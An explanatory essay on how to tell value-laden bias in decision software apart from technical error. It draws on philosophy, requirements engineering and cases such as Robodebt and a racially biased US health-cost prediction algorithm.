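# Detecting value-laden bias in software, as distinct from technical error

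## What counts as bias and what counts as an error?

Computer programs help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a visit from a social worker, and they can treat people unfairly through technical error or value-laden bias. A technical error is a coding slip, wrong formula or data-processing mistake that makes a program depart from its specification or from correct mathematics. Value-laden bias occurs when a program works as its designers intended but systematically puts some people at a disadvantage because its design reflects a norm, a value or an assumption about the world. People can disagree about whether such bias is justified. Hand-written rules can contain it as easily as models that learn from data.

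In an invented example, a program picks applicants to interview for a paid apprenticeship. Its designers' written rule gives two points for each full year of work experience, takes five from anyone who has spent more than twelve months in a row out of work, and grants an interview to everyone with twelve points or more. The programmer typed the cutoff as "more than twelve" instead of "twelve or more". Ben has worked for six years without a break. He scores 12, and the program rejects him. Ana has worked for eight years and also spent fourteen months at home with a newborn child. She scores 16 − 5 = 11, and the program rejects her too.

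Ben lost his interview because of a coding error. Anyone who compares the code with the written rule can find it, and changing one symbol fixes it. Ana was rejected in accordance with the rule. The designers added the penalty because they took a long gap as a sign of weak commitment, and if most of the applicants with long gaps are mothers, the penalty falls mainly on mothers. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever testers use to judge whether an observed output is right or wrong. The written rule is a good oracle for Ben's case, but by the same oracle Ana's result is correct. A critic who disagrees has to appeal to something outside the rule, such as facts about why people leave work, employment law, or a view of what employers owe to parents. The designers may have answers to all of these arguments.

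### Bias as deviation from a standard

People use the word "bias" both as a description and as an accusation, which causes trouble here. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, proposed an older, neutral sense, in which bias is deviation from a standard. Depending on the standard, the bias can be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological. For example, an estimate that misses the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgement that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, later narrowed the definition to systematic deviation. They added that bias depends on more than the code, since the same program for predicting which students need support could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

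The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London give the example of two professions in the United States. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions had a statistical bias relative to the general population. To judge whether either also had a moral bias, one needs a view of how jobs ought to be distributed and some facts about how the existing distribution came about. Danks and London suggest that a shortage of women may be better evidence of discrimination than a shortage of men, given the history of discrimination against women at work.

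Developers can introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps allocate health care. Its decisions will affect the population's future health, so an algorithm that learns accurately from present records may perpetuate an injustice. Suppose people in a poor district now get half as many specialist appointments as equally sick people elsewhere. The developers could train the algorithm on records altered to show equal numbers. The resulting system would be biased relative to the existing population, but not relative to the moral standard the developers chose.

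Legal standards can conflict with statistical ones in a similar way. The law sometimes forbids the use of information that would improve a prediction. A system that uses the information violates the legal standard, and one that ignores it deviates from the statistical standard. No system can be unbiased by every standard in such a case, and Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" still has a clear meaning there. They think that merely calling an algorithm biased is uninformative. Whoever does so should name the standard and say whether departing from it is objectionable, all things considered. In the apprenticeship program, Ben's rejection deviates from the written rule, while Ana's deviates from a standard of fair treatment for parents that the rule does not mention.

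Danks and London trace algorithmic bias to five sources:

- **Training data.** A self-driving car that has learned only in Pittsburgh picks up Pittsburgh's driving customs, which is a problem if its makers intend it for the whole country.
- **Algorithmic focus.** The system uses information that it ought not to use, or leaves out information that would have improved its predictions.
- **Algorithmic processing.** The method of calculation itself deviates from a statistical standard. Developers often choose this on purpose, for example by smoothing noisy data to get more reliable predictions.
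- **Transfer context.** Someone uses the system outside its intended setting, as when software from a research hospital goes to a rural clinic with fewer resources.
- **Interpretation.** Users misread the output. A "surveillance value" might stand for the probability that a person is doing something suspicious, or only for uncertainty about who the person is.

A coding slip is not on this list, and all five can occur in a program that meets its specification to the letter.

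A drawback of the neutral definition is that it counts many plain mistakes as biases. The philosopher Thomas Kelly faces the same problem with a related definition in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, which defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Someone who makes the same mistake in every long division fits that definition, but few people would call him biased. Kelly replies that a useful theoretical concept may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the difference is too large for that reply to work. The reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision when the defender is at fault, and who does this equally often to both teams. The reviewer argues that this referee is incompetent but favours nobody.

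Philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes an alternative to Kelly's account in which a bias is whatever tips a reasoner towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. One example is the assumption, built into human vision, that light comes from above. Machine learning researchers have long used "inductive bias" in much the same sense, for the assumptions a learning algorithm needs to generalise to new cases. Kelly himself allows a non-pejorative sense of the word, for things like coins and dice, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one.

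### Bias as unfair discrimination

A narrower definition is more useful for finding unfair software. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum developed the best-known one in the 1990s. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a design workshop, gives their definition, under which a computer technology is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

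Under this definition, bias must be both systematic and unfair, which excludes a single, random unfair result and a systematic error with no unfair outcome. The slip in the apprenticeship program is systematic, since it turns away every applicant with exactly twelve points. If those applicants are a mixed group, the program is faulty but not biased, like the incompetent referee. But if a local training scheme for refugees produced applicants who nearly always scored exactly twelve, the slip would repeatedly shut refugees out for no good reason, and Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition would seem to cover it. So a technical error can cause bias in their sense, though it would still not be value-laden bias, because no one chose the stricter cut-off.

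Friedman and Nissenbaum classify biases by their source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, including the attitudes of individual designers and clients, and it can enter a system unintentionally. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Huff and Cooper, who showed that software designers sometimes unknowingly produce software that suits males better than females.

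Technical bias comes from how designers resolve technical problems: the limits of hardware and software, imperfect random number generators, or the attempt to put human matters into a form a computer can handle, for example by turning a quality into a number. The workshop report's example is voting by computer punch card. The interface's physical design and long written directions made the system hard for voters with little education to understand. These voters were more likely to spoil their votes by leaving a position blank or choosing more than one person for it.

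Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is complete, when knowledge, users or cultural values have changed. For example, much American educational software of the time consisted of games that rewarded competitive and individualistic play. Pupils from a culture that favours cooperation over competition could be at a disadvantage when using it.

"Technical bias" is easy to misread as "technical error". The term describes the origin of an unfair outcome, whereas an error is a failure to do what the specification requires. The punch-card system could count every card exactly as specified and still be technically biased. Some faults might be both, such as a poor random number generator that makes a lottery program unfair and breaches its specification. A single rule can also combine categories of bias. Ana's penalty comes partly from an existing attitude towards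 people who leave work and partly from the convenience of expressing commitment as a number.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

If an error is a departure from the specification, what counts as an error depends on what a specification is and what it leaves out. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, deals with this question. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a widely used framework in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave recounts that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better.

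A requirement is something that the customer wants the system to bring about in the world. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, in terms of the things that it can sense and control. A domain assumption is something that the design takes to be true of the people or the setting, whatever the program does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, connects the three in a short formula:

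E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign between them means that R follows logically from E and S together.

Jackson gives the example of a lift car that is required to stop at the right floor. The program cannot observe the car directly, but a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car is known to coast another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore be to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, which leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car instead coasted 12 inches, it would stop nearly four inches too high, even though the program met its specification. Jackson writes that software may satisfy its specification and still have disastrous results, and he separates failures of this kind from ordinary programming errors,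 such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

The formula shows where the apprenticeship program goes wrong. Suppose the requirement (R) is to choose people who will finish the apprenticeship. The designers assumed (E) that a long career gap makes this less likely, and the scoring rule is the specification (S). In Ben's case the program fails to meet S. In Ana's case it meets S, but E may be false. If parents who return to work finish as often as anyone else, the rule does not serve its purpose. But E might be true, or the employer's real requirement might be to choose people who are unlikely ever to take leave. E, S and R could then all fit together, and Ana would still have a complaint about R. The formula can't settle whether the employer ought to want R, because it shows only whether a program will achieve what the customer wants.

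Assumptions can also go out of date. Jackson points out that E has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and that human habits are hard to predict. Emergent bias often arises this way, when a design relies on assumptions that were reasonably accurate for its first users but are wrong for later ones.

Definitions in this field do not always separate assumptions from knowledge, but the difference matters for detecting bias. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that restates Zave and Jackson's definitions, has a single entry for "domain knowledge or domain assumption". Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field in which people will use the software, including its facts, history, law and accepted practice. It allows someone to notice that an assumption is false or that a rule is unfair. An experienced recruiter may know that most long gaps in local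 CVs are years spent on child care, but may never have written it down. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 75 papers, notes that such knowledge is often tacit and resides in people's expertise and in organisations' processes. Acquiring, formalising and maintaining it are recurring problems in the papers surveyed.

### Groups, proxies and rates

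A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A feature that carries information about a protected characteristic is a proxy for it. The apprenticeship program doesn't use an applicant's sex, but it does use career gaps, which are a proxy for sex where mostly women have them. Johnson imagines an admissions officer who looks only at standardised test scores and deliberately avoids any information about gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, one can make a case that his method is still biased against them.

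"Proxy" also commonly means a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Designers of predictive models need such proxies when they choose a target variable, the quantity the model predicts. Fazelpour and Danks discuss universities that want to predict "student success", which could mean grades, later salary or the respect of fellow students. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades may matter. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades could hurt their chances of admission or financial aid more than one that predicts second-year grades. The same first-year model could benefit them if the university used it to decide who gets extra support.

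The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the system selects. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the system selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women, the rates are 50% and 30%. In US employment practice, a group faces adverse impact when its rate is markedly lower than that of the group with the highest rate. A fairness metric is a formula that compares decisions or errors across groups in this way. Different metrics can give conflicting results for the same system. A bias audit examines a system for unfair treatment of groups, often using these metrics.

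A prediction can be wrong in two ways. If the apprenticeship score is used to predict who will finish, a false positive is an applicant whom the program picks but who then drops out, and a false negative is one whom it rejects but who would have finished. Which kind hurts the person depends on how the prediction is used. In a program that flags benefit claimants for fraud, for example, a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion. Neither kind necessarily involves a technical error, since even a correctly coded model will make some wrong predictions. False negatives in selection are also hard to count. Fazelpour and Danks observe that a university has no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and the apprenticeship office has no such data on Ana.

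## How can a value judgement be told apart from a mistake?

Anyone with the code and the written rule can see that Ben's rejection was a mistake. Real cases are often harder, because the written rule may itself be wrong, and people who object to a decision can disagree about whether it came from a mistake or a policy. Two tests help. One is to trace the bad result back through the design to find a step that failed. The other is to ask whether designers with different values would have had good reason to build the program differently.

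### Which step failed?

Jackson's formula connects the specification (S) and the assumptions about the environment (E) to the requirement (R). To cover coding slips as well, it needs another line for the program (P):

P ⊨ S

E, S ⊢ R

The line for P means that the program always behaves as the specification demands. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products with learned models, uses the same pair of conditions under different letters. The chapter *Gathering Requirements* lists the ways they can fail, with the example of a smartwatch that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for help:

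- The program departs from the specification. The watch waits 120 seconds before calling, when the specification gives 30.
- The specification is wrong. It omits to say that the watch should not call if the wearer presses a cancel button.
- An assumption is false. The designers took it that GPS works reliably inside buildings.
- The requirement is wrong. Nobody considered falls away from home, so the watch sends help to the wearer's house.
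- The parts do not fit together. Phone connections sometimes fail, but the specification makes no provision for a second attempt.

Kästner reserves the word "bug" for a mismatch between program and specification. The software on a Lufthansa plane that ran off a runway in Warsaw in 1993 had no bug in this sense. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing and are extremely dangerous in the air, so the software had to block them until the plane was on the ground. The software could not observe that directly, so the designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, the wheels slid, one landing gear carried too little weight, and the software blocked the reversers for several seconds after touchdown. The code matched the specification and the requirement was sensible, but the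 assumption was false.

In *Requirements and Risks*, a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, Kang cites a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code. Most failures came from poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The share could be different for unfair decisions, which are rarely fatal. But Kästner also thinks that false assumptions are a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes in almost all discussions of fairness, even though engineers focus mostly on coding mistakes and have plenty of tools for finding them.

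In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) applied Jackson's scheme to unfair algorithms. They object that most research on algorithmic fairness describes only S. It guarantees certain properties of a program's inputs and outputs without examining E or saying what a fair result in the world (R) would be. They imagine an algorithm that distributes police officers fairly among neighbourhoods. The design in effect assumes that a police patrol affects everyone in the same way. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, a fair distribution of officers can still do them more harm.

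### Three faults in a benefit program

In an invented example, the law grants a benefit for any month in which a person's income is below 1,000. The agency receives only annual income figures, so the specification tells the program to divide each figure by 12 and to pay for the whole year if the result is below 1,000. A fruit picker earns 2,000 a month for six months and nothing for the other six. Her annual income is 12,000, and 12,000 ÷ 12 = 1,000, which is not below the limit. The program refuses her for the whole year, although the law entitles her to six months of benefit. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, relied on a similar averaging step.)

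Suppose nobody disputes the law. The program meets its specification, so the fault is in E. The specification produces the required result only if people earn about the same amount every month, as a clerk on 900 a month does but the fruit picker does not. The same assumption can also lead to overpayment. Someone who earns 500 a month for eleven months and 6,000 in the twelfth averages about 958, so the program pays for all twelve months, including the one with 6,000.

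Suppose the programmer also types 10 instead of 12. The clerk's annual income of 10,800 becomes 1,080 a month, and the program refuses him. P now fails to satisfy S. A tester can find the mistake by comparing P with S, without knowing anything about claimants' lives, and nobody is likely to defend it.

Suppose instead that the arithmetic is right, the agency has accurate monthly figures, and the law counts a partner's income towards the limit of 1,000. A woman who earns 600 and whose partner earns 900 gets nothing. Every step is correct, so she can only object to R. Supporters may say that couples share rent and food, and that public money should go to the poorest households. Critics may say that the rule makes one adult dependent on another, and that it mainly affects women where women are usually the lower earners. Better data on household budgets could narrow this disagreement but would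 probably not end it.

Zave and Jackson distinguish assumptions from requirements by grammatical mood. Assumptions are in the indicative, and requirements are in the optative, which expresses wishes. The assumption "People earn the same amount every month" can be checked against payslips and found to be false. The requirement "Couples with a joint income of 1,500 should get no benefit" can be unjust, unlawful or foolish, but it can't be proved false with payslips.

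It can be hard to tell which step failed, because the answer depends on what people wrote down or had in mind. If the specification had told the program to use each month's income, and the programmer had used the average because monthly figures were hard to get, the same line of code would be a technical error. If nobody at the agency had thought about uneven incomes, the designers would have made a bad inference, since an average of 1,000 doesn't imply an income of 1,000 in every month, but they would have held no false belief about claimants. Few agencies keep records good enough to show which of these happened, and an outsider can't tell from the code alone.

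Writing down more requirements can therefore turn some value-laden bias into detectable error. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* that discrimination often results from fairness requirements that nobody specified well or verified. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) notes that developers often treat fairness as an afterthought. If the agency had required that people with the same monthly legal entitlement receive the same payment, a tester could have caught the averaging rule with a single seasonal worker's payslips.

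But someone has to decide what the fairness requirement should be. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) points out that common definitions of fairness, such as equality of opportunity and demographic parity (equal selection rates), rest on different normative assumptions, and that whoever turns an ethical or legal norm into a technical constraint brings their own interpretation to it. A requirement that is fair to couples as households may be unfair to the partners as individuals. A tester can check whether the program meets either version of the requirement, but the check can't show which version the agency should have chosen.

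Kulynych and colleagues, who use Jackson's scheme themselves, object that it assumes the machine is built to solve a problem and improve something. It does not account for the power or financial incentives of the organisation that sets the requirement. A program might allocate housing among applicants with perfect fairness even though all of the housing is unsafe. A rental platform might treat its users equally while raising rents for neighbours who never use it. In such cases a critic has to argue that the requirement, R, is incomplete.

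### Would different values have led to a different program?

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson propose that an algorithm contains an essential value judgement if and only if, other things being equal, designers who accept different value judgements would have a rational reason to design it differently or to choose a different algorithm for the same problem.

Sorting words into alphabetical order is free of value judgements by this test, since each list has only one correct order, whatever the designer's ethics. Using alphabetical order to hand out scarce places would involve a value judgement, because it favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. A program that ranks options by criteria its user has entered can also be free of value judgements, even though it produces statements such as "Option X is best". It works out what follows from the user's goals, and designers with different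 goals could agree on how to do that.

One example of a value-laden algorithm comes from medical imaging. To estimate how much blood a heart contains, software divides a scan into light areas, which it counts as blood, and dark areas, which it counts as muscle. The image is noisy and the border between these areas is blurred, so a designer has to pick a brightness threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller estimate of blood volume, which can change the diagnosis in a borderline case. No principle of physics or mathematics determines the correct threshold, and engineers typically choose one that seems reasonable. Their choice affects how many healthy people the software wrongly flags (false positives) and how many sick people it misses (false negatives).

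One can calculate the best threshold for a program that estimates the probability *p* that a patient has a disease. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct results cost nothing. If the program flags the patient, the expected cost is the chance that she is healthy times the cost of a false positive, or (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. If it does not flag her, the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is better when

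(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>

and rearranging gives

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If missing a disease and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If missing a disease is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A patient with a 30% probability of disease goes for further tests if the threshold is 0.1 but goes home if it is 0.5.

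A programmer who means to weigh false positives against false negatives at 1 to 9, but enters a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.1, has made a technical error, because the threshold follows from the ratio by arithmetic. The ratio itself is a judgement about how bad it is to frighten a healthy person compared with leaving a sick one untreated. Medical facts bear on it, such as how dangerous the disease is and how risky the follow-up tests are, but people who agree on all of these facts can still choose different ratios. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson suggest that doctors treating individual patients will usually want few false negatives, while a scientist gathering statistics may prefer few false positives, because later research builds on the results. They recommend that designers leave the choice to users where possible and otherwise make it visible.

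A specification may omit the choice between erring towards false alarms and erring towards missed disease. Companies often reuse image-processing components from earlier products and rely on their formal descriptions, which typically don't include this choice. Two components could therefore meet the same description equally well but err in opposite directions.

The same test works for explicit questions of fairness. The chapter *Fairness* in Kästner's textbook discusses mortgage decisions. A designer who believes in equal treatment would assess every applicant by expected ability to repay, even if one group ends up with fewer loans. A designer who wants more equal outcomes might accept riskier loans to members of groups that past discrimination has left with less wealth. Both designers have rational reasons. Whether a program may use a particular attribute also depends on the field: US law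 forbids a bank to use an applicant's sex in a mortgage decision, but a doctor diagnosing breast cancer should take it into account.

One weakness of the criterion is that the result depends on how narrowly one describes the task. "Find the diseased cells" leaves room for different values, but "Mark every cell whose probability of disease exceeds 0.1" leaves almost none. A programmer who receives the second instruction can truthfully say that her code contains no value judgement of her own, because the judgement is in the specification. Anyone applying the test to a finished program should therefore start from the problem the organisation wanted to solve, and ask which alternatives it had.

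A program can also be value-laden without being biased. A low threshold for heart scans may affect borderline patients of every kind. It leads to value-laden bias only if the burden falls systematically on some people and they have grounds to contest it. The burden might fall more on one ethnic group, for example, if its healthy members more often have scans that look borderline.

### Why false assumptions fall between the two

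In the benefit program, nobody's values give them a reason to divide by 10 when calculating a twelve-month average, but different values do give people reasons to count a partner's income or leave it out. The averaging rule is harder to classify because it has some features of both a mistake and a value judgement.

It resembles a mistake because facts can refute it. An official who sees from the fruit picker's payslips that her income is uneven can conclude that the program is failing to deliver what the law promises, without changing any view about who deserves help. Kang's lecture includes a similar case from medicine. Users of IBM's Watson system complained that it suggested treatments that were not available in their area, which presumably nobody at IBM considered desirable.

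But the program carries out the assumption exactly as designed, so comparing the code with the specification reveals no error. Only someone who knows how seasonal workers earn their living can notice the fault. Araújo and colleagues report that validating requirements depends heavily on this kind of domain knowledge. As Zave puts it, the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, and one doesn't learn about it from the code.

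Values also affect how often a designer will accept an assumption being false. Suppose the software assumes that claimants have steady incomes, and 97 in 100 do. The agency may call the assumption good enough, since monthly reporting would burden everyone and some people would fail to send in their forms. A critic may answer that the remaining three are among the poorest claimants and lose half a year's support. They disagree about which errors are worse, much as people might when choosing a medical threshold. The designers also decided which assumptions to check, and they may have checked those that could cost the agency money more carefully than those that could cost claimants money.

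A practical way to tell a value judgement from a mistake would be to show the designers the evidence and see what they do. If they change the program because it fails the people it was meant to serve, the averaging rule was a mistake. If they keep it because it is cheap, then from then on the fruit picker's refusal reflects a decision about whose losses matter. Some supporters of the partner rule may rely on the factual belief that couples pool their money, and would give up the rule if surveys showed that many don't. Others would keep it because they think partners ought to support each other.

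These cases count as value-laden bias when the disadvantage is systematic and contestable, whether or not anyone intended it. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for assessing the fairness of learned models. In its documentation, *Fairness in Machine Learning* traces many harms to how people translate a real-world problem into a prediction task, including the choice of what to predict and which features to use, which is a reason to look for these cases early. It recommends asking about construct validity, which means whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. For example, a yearly average is a poor measure of need in February, even though it is a valid measure of yearly income.

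Software can also make its designers' assumptions false. Kang's example is predictive policing. The police send more patrols to places where the program predicts crime, the patrols record more offences there, and the new records no longer show what the designers assumed they would. A design that passed every check before launch can therefore fail without anyone changing its code or values.

### Can values be confined to goals and thresholds?

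Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that machine learning does not allow the division of labour suggested above, in which accountable people set the goals and decide how serious each kind of error is, and engineers do the rest by neutral methods. The argument applies even to an ideal engineer with no commercial pressures or personal interests. If the division were possible, a search for value-laden bias could concentrate on a few documented decisions.

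Johnson's argument starts from the idea that any finite body of evidence is consistent with many different conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose that every past apprentice who dropped out had a career gap and also lived more than an hour away. The records fit a rule about gaps, a rule about distance and a rule that requires both. A learning algorithm can choose among them only by using assumptions that do not come from the data, such as a preference for simple rules. Ana's chances may depend on which assumption the engineer builds in.

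A defender of neutral methods can accept this and insist on assumptions that serve only the pursuit of truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as marks of a good scientific theory. Johnson replies with an argument from Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist work on science. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, for example, while the feminist list includes novelty. Where accepted theories have helped to justify the subordination of women, preferring theories that agree with them tends to preserve the status quo, and preferring novel ones tends to disturb it. On this view, one can't justify choosing either list without appealing to social values.

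Johnson also finds a deeper version of the argument in Longino, on which even simplicity takes on the values of the society that uses it. The example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes, after trials that did not account for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that women were receiving nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that the researchers' preference for a simple theory, in a society that treated men as the standard case, put women at risk.

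The Ambien example is not decisive, because one could also describe the dose as the result of a false domain assumption, that men and women clear the drug at the same rate. Better measurements corrected that assumption, and nobody had to give up simplicity as a scientific virtue to lower the dose. Social values may well explain why nobody checked for two decades. That would support the claim that values influence which mistakes people make and how long those mistakes last, which is weaker than Johnson's claim.

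The argument from inductive risk seems stronger. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be acceptable, if annoying, in a system that switches on office lights, but unacceptable in a car that has to avoid pedestrians. Engineers therefore need to know how accurate the software has to be, which depends on who would be hurt by its errors.

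Defenders of value-free science reply, as Richard Jeffrey did in 1956, that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. In software, the program would produce a number and a responsible person would apply the threshold. The maker of COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely defendants are to reoffend, describes its scores in roughly this way, as material for practitioners to interpret.

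Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that 0.3 is the right degree of confidence, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's side answers that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance, so there is no decision for values to influence. Critics say that real scientists don't reason like this. Johnson concedes that computers might come closer to reasoning this way than people do, but leaves open whether values would still enter elsewhere, for example through the choice of a type of probability distribution.

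Johnson mainly answers that the reply, even if it succeeds, protects very little software, because most programs go beyond reporting probabilities to classify, rank, filter and decide. The reply also does not answer Longino's argument, since engineers still have to justify the methods that produce the probabilities. And where people treat a score as authoritative, a mistaken score does harm even if its makers called it advice.

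The reply has a further problem. The apprenticeship program might report only that Ana has a 70% probability of completing the apprenticeship. To produce that number, someone had to decide what "completing" means, including whether it covers a trainee who takes parental leave and comes back a year later. The probability could be accurate and still rest on a definition that Ana would dispute.

If Johnson is right, a search for value-laden software would find nearly all software that makes predictions about people, so the label "value-laden" would be a poor sign of a problem. A technical error, such as dividing by the wrong number, would still be a mistake whatever value judgements the program also contains. It is more useful to ask which of a program's value judgements put people at a systematic disadvantage, and whether those people could reasonably contest them.

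### Programs that change the norms around them

Both tests assume that the field's norms exist before the software is introduced. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss argues that software can also change how people think about the field in which they use it. Pruss calls this domain distortion and illustrates it with programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which some US judges consult when sentencing.

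Legal formalists hold that laws have a determinate meaning, so each case has one correct answer that a judge can derive from the rules. Legal realists reply that judges do, and should, consider things outside the text, such as changed social conditions. Many scholars take positions in between, including Ronald Dworkin, who thought that legal principles constrain judges but that applying them always requires interpretation. A risk program always gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, and can't reinterpret a rule when the world changes. Pruss concludes that a court which adopts such a program to make sentences consistent has sided with the formalists, perhaps without noticing.

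The other part concerns the purpose of punishment. Courts traditionally keep the question of guilt separate from the choice of sentence. A risk program brings a prediction of future guilt into the sentence for a present crime. It may also use facts such as education and family relationships, which may help to predict crime but have little to do with how much punishment a person deserves. Pruss argues that this makes sense only if punishment is meant to control crime, not to give offenders what they deserve. Legislators and judges have long argued about which purpose punishment should serve, and a court that buys this software can end up choosing crime control.

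One objection is that courts had mechanical rules long before they had risk programs. A US law of 1984 led to sentencing guidelines with a grid of 258 boxes, which set the severity of a sentence partly by the defendant's criminal record. Pruss replies that the guidelines dealt only with sentencing, whereas risk programs blur the line between sentencing and predicting reoffending. Pruss adds that the guidelines' drafters excluded traits such as race and age as morally irrelevant, even where they helped to predict reoffending.

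Pruss qualifies the argument. Judges considered the risk of reoffending before these programs existed, so the line may never have been very sharp. There is also limited evidence on how strongly the software affects their thinking. Early studies in Kentucky found that judges were more likely to override a low risk score in favour of harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black, which suggests they were not mechanically obeying the program. A judge who treats the score as one piece of evidence among many need not be a formalist either.

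Even so, domain distortion would make value-laden bias harder to find, because it affects the standard people use to look for it. Suppose the benefit agency runs its averaging program for ten years, and its staff gradually come to think of a poor person as someone with a low annual income. They would then see nothing wrong with refusing the fruit picker. If an auditor asked them what the benefit was for, they might describe what the program does.

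## How does software that works as designed come to disadvantage people?

The invented benefit program had one doubtful rule, which an auditor could read in a minute. Large systems contain many design decisions, and the harmful one may look like a technical detail. In a US health-care algorithm, the harmful decision was what to predict. In the British score that matches donated livers to patients, it was how many years of benefit from a transplant to count. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a false assumption about how people earn income.

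### Predicting cost in place of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra doctors' appointments for patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest commercial products of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

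The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile whether the programme would help those patients.

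The target variable was therefore cost, although the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs. The manufacturer used cost as a proxy for need, which is sensible on average because sicker people need and receive more care. But the proxy works equally well for everyone only if care for equally sick people costs about the same, whatever their race.

To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Let *R* be the risk score and *Y* the outcome that the score ought to track. The score is calibrated across the two groups if patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average:

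mean(*Y* | *R*, Black) = mean(*Y* | *R*, White)

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly equal costs, but the Black patients were in much worse health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

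This happened because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to research on discrimination by doctors and on Black patients' distrust of the health system.

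Suppose two women have the same illnesses. One sees several specialists, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses most of her appointments, so her care costs $6,200. An accurate model of cost must give the second woman a lower score. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write that the algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Making the model more accurate would not help the second woman.

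The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who automatically qualify from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers reached this figure through a simulation in which they replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model produced it. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which cannot be known in advance. It also exchanged only White patients for Black ones, so sick White patients below the cutoff stayed there. The figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the disparity than to what a new algorithm would achieve.

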